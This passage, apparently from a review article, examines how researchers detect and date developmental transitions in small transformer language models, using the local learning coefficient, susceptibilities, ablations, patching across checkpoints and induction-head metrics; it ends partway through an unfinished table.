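where $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $c$ and $m$ are constants that depend on the landscape. The LLC therefore sets how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the limit on the loss tightens. With a single weight $w$ and its minimum at zero, the volume is just a length:

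| Loss near the minimum | Length of the low-loss region | Effect of making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 100 times shorter | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 10 times shorter | 1/4 |
| 0 (the weight has no effect) | The whole neighbourhood | No change | 0 |

When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, their contributions to the LLC add up. For example, $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1. If all $d$ weights behave like $w^2$, the LLC is $d/2$, so it is a little like a count of the weights that matter. It does not measure steepness, because $100w^2$ rises much faster than $w^2$ but has the same LLC.

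Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used an estimator by Lau and colleagues (2025) that perturbs the weights and measures how much the loss rises:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

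- $w^*$ is the set of weights at the checkpoint, and $w$ is a perturbed version of it.
- $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples of text.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many perturbed versions.
- $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*, which sets how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss.

The perturbed weights come from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

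The first term favours weights with low loss, and the second keeps them close to the checkpoint, with $\gamma$ setting how close. A case with one weight shows why the estimator works. If the loss is $aw^2$ and we ignore the second term, $p(w)$ is a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta a)$. The average loss is then $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 for any steepness $a$. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, the same calculation gives 1/4.

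Hoogland and colleagues drew the perturbed weights using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of text, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise. For their main language model, they ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with $n\beta$ set to about 21.7. If the loss along the chains averaged 2 above the checkpoint's loss, the estimate would be about 43 ($21.7 \times 2$). They reused the same noise and batches at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother. The estimates for the whole run took around 200 hours on one GPU.

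The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler could then move to points with lower loss, which would make the estimate too low. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by making $\gamma$ large enough, but they regard why the method works away from a minimum as an open problem. Their measurements during training are therefore repeatable, but it is uncertain how they relate to the theoretical quantity.

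### Plateaus as stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levels off. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models where many settings of the weights give the same predictions. With $n$ examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest *free energy*, approximately

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

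A solution with a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10 has lower free energy than one with a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 40 until $n$ reaches about 31,000. After that, the more accurate solution has the lower free energy. If training favored the solution with the lowest free energy, a model would stay near one solution for a while and then move to a more complex one, so its LLC curve would have plateaus with rises in between.

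The theory describes Bayesian inference and does not prove that ordinary training, which is a different process, behaves the same way. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments on very small networks, where both ordinary training and Bayesian inference went through rapid transitions that showed up in the local learning coefficient (LLC).

The researchers smooth the LLC curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and mark a boundary where the slope reaches zero. If the curve only pauses before continuing in the same direction, the slope may never reach zero, so they also accept points where it is within a chosen tolerance of zero. The boundaries they find depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance.

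Boundaries of this kind mark pauses, so any transition should lie between two of them, in a stage that can be long. A change-point test tries to mark the change itself.

### One training run, stage by stage

The language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, using a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. The LLC curve gave five stages:

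- **LM1 (steps 0–900).** The model learned which token tends to follow which. The researchers compared its predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was closest at around the end of this stage, when the score was 0.3 above the best possible value.
- **LM2 (steps 900–6,500).** Removing the information about token positions began to harm predictions. The model also improved on common sequences of three and four tokens, by more than it improved on ordinary text at the same positions. Because the vocabulary is so small, many of these sequences are single words in pieces, such as "L/in/ux". Some of the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream.
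- **LM3 (steps 6,500–8,500).** Two heads in the first layer attended more and more to the previous token. The LLC fell during this stage, which suggests that the model became simpler in some way.
- **LM4 (steps 8,500–17,000).** Prefix-matching scores rose for two heads in the second layer, and the model became better at using its context. The previous-token scores continued to rise.
- **LM5 (steps 17,000–50,000).** The researchers found no significant change.

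Several of these changes continue across stage boundaries. For example, attention to the previous token began to increase in LM2 and was still rising in LM4. LM4 also lasted 8,500 steps, as long as all the earlier training combined, so its two boundaries alone do not show an abrupt transition.

The prefix-matching result needs to be checked before anyone reuses it. Olsson and colleagues measured attention to the token *after* the earlier occurrence of the current token, but the appendix by Hoogland and colleagues describes attention to the earlier occurrence itself. Unless the appendix describes the score incorrectly, their score measures a different behaviour.

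Hoogland and colleagues repeated the run with different initial weights and batch orders. All five seeds had stages LM1 to LM4, so those boundaries are unlikely to be random noise. In three of the five, the method also divided LM5. The researchers draw no conclusion from these late divisions because the estimates are noisy by then.

### Susceptibilities and the "spacing fin"

The LLC gives one number for the whole model, so it cannot show which components or tokens are involved in a change. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same 3-million-parameter model with a more detailed measure. A *susceptibility* describes how one component affects the prediction of one token in its context. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$, it is

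$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right].$$

The covariance is over small perturbations of the weights, as in the LLC estimator. Here $L$ is the overall loss, $\phi_C$ is the rise in $L$ when only the weights in $C$ change, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token. If the perturbations of a head that raise $L$ the most also make $y$ especially hard to predict, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably supports that prediction. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

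The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues plotted these in two dimensions at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 using UMAP, which places points with similar values near each other. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, about when the induction heads formed, tokens that continue a repeated sequence became separate from the rest. These tokens' average susceptibilities had been changing slowly since about step 2,000.

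The maps also showed that a group of spaces and line breaks had split off from the other tokens by step 9,000, which nobody had been looking for. Most were spaces that followed other spaces, as in indented code. By the end of training, the group formed what Wang and colleagues call the *spacing fin*, a projection from the main body of the map. Tokens further out along the fin tended to have more spaces before them, so the model may have developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads.

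The pattern looked similar in all four seeds, but Wang and colleagues cannot fully explain how the model would do the counting. They add that the tokeniser, which often treats spaces as separate tokens, probably makes the structure more prominent. The relevant susceptibilities began to change at around step 1,000, and the fin's shape was still changing after step 17,500. The spacing fin is a good lead on a new mechanism, but little so far indicates that it appeared abruptly.

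### When two measurements agree

Agreement between two measurements is weaker evidence of a transition when the measurements are related, though researchers often treat it as confirmation of both. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks how far vocabulary statistics depart from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. Their spread and their overall distance from the Poisson distribution change sharply at the same time, and the paper takes this as evidence of a genuine reorganisation rather than an artefact of one metric. But a change in a distribution's spread usually changes its distance from a Poisson distribution too, so the two statistics would tend to move together whatever the cause.

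A detector and a measure of structure, such as the LLC and a prefix-matching score, have less in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence. It can still mislead if researchers look for the structure only after seeing the boundary. Hoogland and colleagues defined their stages first and then searched for matching changes, as they openly state. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but a long enough search will find some matches by chance.

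As a rough calculation, suppose a metric has one bend, equally likely to fall anywhere between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale, and that the bend counts as a match if it falls within about 25% of one of the four boundaries. About 26% of that range is close enough to a boundary, so an unrelated metric would match by chance about that often. With ten independent metrics, the chance of at least one match would be about 95%.

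Using the same match as evidence for both a transition and its detector is circular. If a researcher accepts a transition in the model's use of position at step 900 because the LLC has a boundary there, that transition cannot also be evidence that the LLC detects transitions. Either the transition or the detector needs independent evidence.

The match with induction heads has some of that support. Olsson and colleagues had already shown that these heads form in small attention-only models and had defined the main scores for measuring them, so Hoogland and colleagues had less freedom to choose a metric that fitted their boundaries. This makes LM4 the best evidence from the language model that the LLC responds to a known change, though it covers only one kind of event. Hoogland and colleagues also chose to measure common token sequences and the use of position, but they had no established date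 for when either should change.

Their second model, a small transformer that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context, offers a different kind of support. Late in training, its LLC fell sharply while its performance on typical problems kept improving. Over the same period, many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. This would make the output insensitive to many other weights, which should lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. If they are right, the two measurements are connected by more than their timing.

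The susceptibility maps add less independent support than they seem to. Wang and colleagues chose the four checkpoints to match the LLC stages. A susceptibility is also approximately the rate at which a component's own LLC changes when a given continuation becomes slightly more common in the data, so the two methods could share errors.

Predicting a transition before it happens would avoid much of this problem, because nobody could fit the explanation to a boundary they had already seen. According to Barez and colleagues, no one has yet done this with the LLC.

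### What an unexplained boundary can mean

LM5 is the obvious case of a stage without an explanation, but its start could simply mark the point where the induction circuit was nearly complete. It ends at step 50,000 because training ended there. The extra divisions within LM5 that appeared in three of the seeds are harder to explain.

The late boundaries could come from noise in the estimates or from a real change that none of the metrics captured, such as one set of heads replacing another, which Xu reports in larger models. The original metrics did miss at least one structure in this model, the spacing fin. Until someone identifies the cause, researchers assessing the method should count a late boundary as neither a discovery nor a false alarm.

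The absence of a boundary is just as hard to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC of a whole model, so a smaller circuit could form abruptly within a stage without visibly changing the curve.

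## What evidence turns a candidate into a verified, dated transition?

Six kinds of test can help verify a candidate transition. Researchers have used each of them, but the list is a synthesis rather than an agreed standard. Barez and colleagues propose a general framework for judging claims about a model's internals, which they call a starting point whose thresholds may lack a theoretical basis.

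Verifying a candidate transition requires a mechanism that has survived at least one causal test. Patching between checkpoints and interventions on training strengthen the causal claim, while repeated runs show how far the result applies beyond the original run.

### Is the change abrupt on a continuous measure?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In reply to such claims, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that performance changes smoothly and predictably when it is scored continuously. Both papers compared models of different sizes, but the objection applies equally to checkpoints of one model. Repeating the measurement with a continuous score tests whether a jump comes only from marking each answer right or wrong.

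Several studies have found jumps of different kinds that survive this check. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice questions using accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. On all three measures, performance began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. However, the paper plotted performance against loss, which falls slowly late in training, so a sharp bend in the curve could still span a long stretch of training.

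*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looked at differences between seeds. In one experiment, models learned addition and then had to add numbers of unfamiliar length. Their scores fell into two clusters, success and failure. To check whether exact matching had caused this, the researchers replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_{i} L_i(x).$$

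Here $X$ is the set of test examples and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of example $x$. The two clusters remained, so thresholds alone did not produce them. But two clusters of final scores do not show how quickly any one model improved.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work by Gu and colleagues (2025) on models that learned facts from synthetic biographies mixed into web text. Sharp transitions appeared in the validation loss, a continuous metric, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation cannot cover every reported jump, and each candidate needs its own check. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some genuine discontinuities might exist.

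A continuous score can also make steady improvement look like a sudden transition. Probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the right token and the probability of all other tokens. Suppose the log-odds rise steadily from −8 to 8 over 16,000 steps. The probability stays below 2% for the first 4,000 steps, then goes from 12% to 88% between steps 6,000 and 10,000, so about three quarters of the increase happens in a quarter of the time. Researchers should therefore plot the log-odds or the loss as well as the probability.

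*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, including varying the prompts and separating easy examples from hard ones, because mixing them can create an apparent threshold. The survey also reports the more basic objection that no performance curve can settle whether an ability is emergent without an internal mechanism that explains it.

### Could the proposed mechanism turn out to be wrong?

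A mechanism is specific enough to test if some result would count against it. The account of induction heads meets this standard because it rules out many results, including the formation of the circuit in a standard one-layer transformer. A claim such as "the attention heads reorganise" is compatible with almost any result.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) provides a model for stating such conditions. The researchers had identified internal features that might represent violations of grammatical rules, and they tested the features by removing them. The proposal had to meet three conditions in the same layer:

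- Removing the features makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, and does so more than removing random features.
- It leaves the probability of well-formed sentences almost unchanged, with no significant difference from the random controls.
- It affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

The comparison with random features helps separate the specific effect of ablating the chosen features from the ordinary effect of an ablation, and the other conditions rule out general damage. For a claim about a transition, a further condition could be that the same features do not have these effects well before the stated date.

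Showing that a model contains some information is not enough to verify a transition. Researchers call a classifier like those Rahbar trained a *probe*, and a property it can read from the activations *decodable*. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use a decodable property, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can even exploit noise.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how large the difference between decodable and used information can be. They split the activations at a layer into many components and learned a mask that kept, weakened or removed each one. A penalty encouraged the mask to keep as little as possible. They then put the masked activations back into the model and measured the effect on new text. Each mask had a different target to preserve:

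| What the mask had to preserve | Share of components kept | Loss of accuracy in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 73.0% | 0.37 points |
| What a trained translator and the model's output layer could read from them | 83.4% | 0.47 points |
| The full model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 points |

With only 6.6% of the components, the reconstructed activations were almost as inaccurate as if every activation had been replaced by the average, but the models' predictions changed little (medians over seven models). Much of the decodable information was apparently not needed for these predictions.

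The exact percentages depend on how the researchers split the activations and on the strength of the penalty, which they did not vary. They also had only one training run per model. Even so, the result is a good reason not to date a transition with a probe, because information may be decodable long before the model uses it. Bernas and colleagues warn against treating their results across checkpoints as onset times.

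### Does removing the structure matter only after it forms?

Verifying a transition requires ablations at several checkpoints, because an ablation at one checkpoint shows only that the structure matters at that point in training. Before the transition, removing the heads that will later form the structure should do no more harm than removing other heads. The harm should grow as the structure forms and remain afterwards, unless other components take over its function.

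Every ablation also needs controls, because removing almost any head does some damage. Xu compared each group of heads with randomly chosen groups of the same size from the same layers. One head in OLMoE never passed the test for an induction head, but it consistently attended to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing it at the end of training lowered accuracy on the synthetic induction task by 3.2 percentage points. Removing random controls lowered accuracy by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so the head's effect was 5.6 standard deviations above the control average. The result is strong, but Xu used only four to eight random groups per comparison, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

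Xu's ablations also show that the effect of removing heads can depend on the checkpoint. Removing the heads that joined OLMoE's induction circuit late reduced performance by 1.7 points at the first checkpoint and 4.3 points at the last, as we would expect if they contributed more as training went on. Xu could not test a checkpoint from before the transition because OLMoE already had induction heads at its earliest public checkpoint.

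Pythia has earlier checkpoints, but accuracy would be a poor measure of an ablation's effect on them. Before a model can do the task, its accuracy is close to zero and no ablation can lower it much, so finding no effect would not be evidence for or against the heads' involvement. The log-probability of the right answer avoids this problem because it can still fall.

To find out what the model would have learned if the structure had never formed, researchers have to suppress the structure during training, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments on BERT. Even a full series of ablations does not show this.

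### Does the later structure work in the earlier model?

Patching between checkpoints does the reverse of an ablation by giving a model a structure it hasn't yet learned. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest example. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The four tasks were copying a sequence of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

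For each task and each run, the test worked as follows:

1. They found the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the correct token first, and called this the post-emergence model. The checkpoint before it was the pre-emergence model.
2. They ran the post-emergence model on the prompt and recorded where every head attended.
3. They ran the pre-emergence model on the same prompt, but made one head use its later attention pattern. They repeated this for each head and measured the change in the probability of the correct token.
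4. They selected the 16 heads with the largest changes and patched all their attention patterns at once.

An attention head outputs $SV$, where $S$ contains its attention weights and $V$ contains the information it can copy from each position. In the earlier model, the patch replaces $S$ with the later model's attention weights $S'$ and keeps $V$, so the head outputs $S'V$.

The 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads had a larger effect. The pre-emergence model could therefore already do much of the rest of the task, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. In the copying task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the number to copy, and the model needed both.

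However, the patch does not show what changed in the weights. A head's attention pattern also depends on the layers below it. If a lower layer has just learned to mark which name appears twice, a higher head may attend to the right name without any change in its own weights. Copying the higher head's pattern into the earlier model also copies the effect of the lower layer's change. Transplanting the head's mature weights would test the head itself more directly.

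The choice of heads is another weakness. Baherwani and colleagues ranked more than a hundred heads by their effect on one prompt, then measured the combined effect of the best 16 on that same prompt. Some of these heads may raise the probability of that answer without helping with the task in general. It would be better to select the heads on one set of prompts, test them on another, and compare them with 16 heads chosen at random from the same layers.

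The overlap between prompts roughly indicates the size of this problem. Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different prompts on the copying task in the 410-million-parameter models. On average, the two sets shared 6 of about 26 different heads, or 23%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The overlap varied widely between seeds. One seed had 10 of 22 heads in common, and another had 2 of 30, barely more than chance. These results cover only the seven seeds that solved every version of the task.

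Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts partly because the date of emergence differed between prompts for the same task. They suggest that a model may learn a general procedure at one time and learn when to apply it at other times. If so, there may be no single date when the model learned to copy, and a date for one prompt should be labelled as the date for that prompt.

They also left out heads whose attention to the first token increased between the two checkpoints from every position. These heads were becoming attention sinks, and in early checkpoints many of them had some of the largest effects. Excluding them makes the remaining patterns easier to interpret, but it could also remove part of the explanation, because a second transition, in attention sinks, might be contributing to the same improvement.

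Researchers can guard against selective choices by making them before seeing the results. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) fixed the seeds, the main place to intervene and the test cases before training four small models to confirm a finding. The test cases were chosen by the logical structure of each question, never by a model's answers. The paper did not study transitions, but the same procedure would suit experiments on them.

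### Does changing the training setup move the date as predicted?

A mechanism that explains when a transition happens should also predict what would make it happen earlier or later. Smeared keys test such a prediction by changing the architecture. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) derived predictions about how the data affects the timing.

The analysis starts with a simple problem. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ components, and the answer depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn which position matters and how to use the vector there. At first it attends equally to all positions, so the last vector gets only $1/T$ of the attention. The model can't quickly learn to use that vector without attending to it more, but training does little to increase that attention until the model can use the vector.

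Two quantities describe the model's progress. Let $w$ measure how far it has learned to transform the vector, and let $\Delta a$ be the amount by which the attention score of the right position exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and near the start they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}.$$

Each quantity speeds up the growth of the other. The solution for attention is

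$$\Delta a = \cosh\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{d}\,T}\right) - 1.$$

If $\sqrt{d}\,T$ is one unit of time, $\Delta a$ is 0.03 after a quarter of a unit, 0.13 after half and 0.54 after one. The loss therefore stays on a plateau and then falls quickly, even though the data and the learning rule never change. The time needed to reduce the loss by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right).$$

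Longer sequences should delay the transition, and repetition should bring it forward. If the useful vector appears $B$ times in the sequence, it receives $B$ times as much attention at the start, so the plateau should be about $B$ times shorter. Simulations of the simple model closely matched these predictions. Zucchet and colleagues then trained small two-layer transformers on a more realistic version of the task. Repetition still shortened the plateau, but only by a factor of $B^{0.8}$, so four appearances made it about three times shorter.

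Repeating the same content across training examples also shortened the plateau. In the simple model, if a fixed vector with $d$ components fills the important position with probability $p$, the plateau should shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}$, or about 4 when $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$. The model first learns what to do with the repeated vector, which helps it learn where to attend for all the others. Repetition also shortened the plateau in transformers, but not by the amount the formula predicts.

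The most relevant test for induction heads used *associative recall*, in which the model sees pairs of tokens and must give the partner of one token. Repetition within a sequence made the transition happen up to 4 times earlier, and repetition across sequences up to 2 times earlier. Too much repetition taught the models shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner, which failed on data without repetition.

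Pretraining on ordinary text follows these predictions less closely. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages with a repeated pair, the induction scores rose more steeply but did not start rising significantly earlier. This may be compatible with the result from Zucchet and colleagues, who dated the transition in associative recall by when the model reached 5% accuracy. A steeper rise reaches any fixed level sooner even if it starts at the same time. Zucchet and colleagues also varied how often the relevant token appeared within a sequence, whereas Aoyama and colleagues varied how many passages contained a repeated pair.

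The results for context length seem to conflict. Longer sequences delayed the transition in associative recall, but in the pretraining runs of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads formed after fewer steps when contexts were longer. Longer passages of real text contain more repeated pairs, and each step also processes more tokens. An intervention is therefore a fair test only if the prediction specifies which other quantities stay fixed and which part of the rise counts as the transition's date.

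Baherwani and colleagues intervened on attention more directly. They trained small models on artificial patterns in which each cell of a row depends on a few neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps regardless of row length. This is good evidence that the search for the right attention pattern caused the delay. However, the correct pattern here depends only on position, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content.

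Baherwani and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The ability to complete a repeated word tended to emerge earlier in these models than in models trained on text alone, but the ability to continue a numbered list did not consistently emerge earlier. An effect on one ability and not another is more informative than a general improvement, since better training could make every ability emerge earlier. They treat these results as preliminary because they used only four seeds.

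### Does it happen again with another seed?

In Baherwani and colleagues' copying task, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied among seeds at each size.

A real transition therefore does not have to occur at the same step in every run. The mechanism should be the same across runs, and so should the order of events if the mechanism implies one. Runs in which the structure never forms are also useful, because the corresponding ability should be missing from them unless the model has found another way to do the task.

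Ten seeds still leave a fair amount of uncertainty. If a transition occurs in all ten runs, the true rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. If it occurs in five out of five, the rate could be as low as 55%. A date from one seed also cannot be assumed to hold for another, so anyone who tests a detector on a public model needs a date for that particular run.

### Giving the date as an interval

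Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B show how to use a few checkpoints to date a transition. The strongest induction head at the end of training is head 4 in layer 4 (L4·H4). Xu set a threshold of 50 for *selectivity*, an attention ratio. This head's selectivity was 3.9 at step 512 and 171.8 at step 3,000, so it crossed the threshold between those steps.

These two measurements show only that L4·H4 crossed the threshold after step 512 and no later than step 3,000. That interval covers about two and a half doublings of training ($\log_2(3{,}000/512) \approx 2.55$), from about 1.1 billion to 6.3 billion tokens.

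It is tempting to choose a single date inside the interval, but the result depends on an arbitrary rule:

| Rule | Estimated step |
|---|---|
| Straight line between the two measurements | 1,195 |
| Midpoint on a logarithmic scale | 1,239 |
| Straight line with both axes logarithmic | 1,685 |
| Ordinary midpoint, the rule Baherwani and colleagues use | 1,756 |

None of these dates has better evidence than the others. The threshold matters much less here, because any value between 3.9 and 171.8 gives the same interval.

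Another table in the same paper helps narrow the date of a different event, the formation of the first induction head. To calibrate the threshold, Xu recorded the highest selectivity of any head at several other checkpoints. At step 1,000 it was 125, while the highest value in 500 draws with a random target position was 7.3. Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, and at least one head had crossed the threshold by then. Xu's account of when heads first passed implies that none had by step 512, though the paper's figures on this are inconsistent. If none had, the first induction head formed between steps 512 and 1,000, within a single doubling of training.

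The table doesn't identify the head, so the interval for L4·H4 is unchanged. The formation of the first induction head and the formation of L4·H4 are separate events with separate dates, and a label must specify which one it means. Measuring L4·H4 at steps 1,000 and 2,000 would narrow its date to one doubling of the step count or less, and both Pythia checkpoints are public.

*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes a change in Pythia that falls in a window where no other public model family has a checkpoint. Researchers can compare other models before and after that window, but they cannot see how quickly the change happened without training new models.

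### Scoring a detector

Detectors often date a change to a single step. The change-point tests that Manna and colleagues used, for example, return one checkpoint. If we compare such a result with a single "true" date, we may reject a correct answer.

Imagine a detector that reports one boundary in Pythia 1B. The first scorer uses the midpoint, step 1,756, as the true date for L4·H4 and accepts anything within 25% of it, from step 1,317 to step 2,195. The other scorers accept any step in the relevant interval:

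| Detector's boundary | Point label for L4·H4 | Interval for L4·H4 (512–3,000) | Interval for the first head (512–1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 900 | Wrong, 49% too early | Compatible | Compatible |
| Step 1,700 | Correct | Compatible | Too late |
| Step 4,000 | Wrong, 128% too late | Too late | Too late |

Under the point label, step 1,700 counts as correct and step 900 as wrong, but the measurements of L4·H4 don't support one over the other. If a new measurement showed that the head had already passed the threshold at step 1,000, both of those judgments would be wrong, whereas the interval label would only need to be narrowed.

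A wide interval is easier to hit by chance. On a logarithmic scale from step 1 to step 143,000, the interval for L4·H4 takes up 15% of the run. A detector that places five boundaries at random would hit it 55% of the time, and would hit the first head's narrower interval 25% of the time. A detector's score should therefore be compared with the score from placing the same number of boundaries at random, using the same available checkpoints.

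## Do previous-token heads form in a transition of their own?

Previous-token heads supply the information that the standard induction circuit needs, so a model must have at least one by the time that circuit works. They might form well before it, in a transition of their own, or develop alongside it as part of the same change. No published experiment settles this. In the run with the most detailed measurements, attention to the previous token began to rise before the induction heads formed and was still rising as they formed.

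### Measuring the heads and the connection between them

An attention matrix sets out where a head attends. Each row is the current position, each column is a position it can attend to, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Here is an invented first-layer head on the text "Dr Varga rang Dr":

| Current token | Dr | Varga | rang | Dr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Varga | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
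| rang | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – |
| Dr | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The weights on the preceding token are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A *previous-token score* is the average of such weights over many sequences. Hoogland and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and recorded only the weight at the last position, which would be 0.7 in this example. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03 on these sequences. The tokens were random apart from an opening marker, so a head could score highly only by attending to the previous position regardless of which token was there.

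The score doesn't show whether another head uses the copied information. *K-composition* measures how far a later head's keys read what an earlier head wrote, and researchers can compute it from the weights alone:

$$\text{K-composition} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns what the earlier head reads at a position into its output, and $W_{QK}$ is the matrix the later head uses to compare queries with keys. The bars denote the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices keeps large weights from raising the score.

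In a toy residual stream with only two directions, the earlier head writes to the first. The score is 1 if the later head's keys read only that direction and 0 if they read only the second. In a real model, unrelated heads overlap a little by chance. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has 256 dimensions, so the typical chance score is about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06.

A high K-composition score does not show what information passes between the heads. The earlier head could write to directions that the later head's keys read while attending to the wrong position, so evidence for a previous-token circuit needs both the K-composition score and a measurement of where the earlier head attends.

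### Two hypotheses

Previous-token heads could form early because they are useful even without induction heads. For example, the next word is often "the" after "according to" but usually a verb after "want to". A model that predicts from "to" alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a previous-token head lets it do so by copying information about the preceding word to the position of "to". If this hypothesis is right, previous-token heads should form in a separate transition, before induction heads do.

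Alternatively, the pattern could grow mainly because induction heads begin to use it. A previous-token head contributes nothing to induction until a later head uses its output, and the later head cannot match anything useful until the previous-token head works. Both would then improve slowly at first and quickly later, as parts of one transition.

A mixture is also possible, in which weak attention to the previous token develops for ordinary prediction and sharpens once induction heads depend on it. Timing alone may not distinguish this from either simpler account. If previous-token heads have their own transition, it should still occur when induction heads cannot form, which is the clearest difference between the two hypotheses.

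### Timing in a small model

In the 3-million-parameter model, previous-token attention and the composition between the heads that later formed the induction circuit both began to increase in stage LM2 (from step 900), and the previous-token scores kept rising through LM4 (to step 17,000). These results support the claim that the heads began to connect before their attention patterns settled. Hoogland and colleagues go further and conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in the model's attention patterns or outputs. That is a little too strong, because they also report the early increase in previous-token attention.

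The early increase fits the first hypothesis. The model also got better at common three- and four-token sequences during LM2, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads may have helped. Removing those heads during LM2 and measuring the loss on these sequences would test this. The early composition and the continued rise in LM4 fit the second hypothesis better. The composition connects the future previous-token heads to the heads that would later perform induction, and the rise continued while the induction heads were forming.

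A rise from LM2 to LM4 spans more than four doublings of training, which is long for a transition, although the curve could still contain a short, steep section. The head scores also come from only one training run, because the five-seed check covered only the LLC stages.

Their other model shows that previous-token attention doesn't require text with repeated phrases. It solved regression problems from sequences of random numerical inputs, each followed by its answer, so it had no repeated sequences to continue. One of its heads still learned to attend to the previous token.

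### Why thirty heads cannot date the first one

Xu's measurements of three larger models seem to show previous-token heads forming at the same time as induction heads, or even later. The study records when a model first had three induction heads at 50 times the baseline attention, and when it first had 30 previous-token heads at 30 times the baseline. The intervals below run from the last listed checkpoint before each mark to the first one at or after it:

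| Model | Total heads | Three induction heads (billion tokens) | Thirty previous-token heads (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
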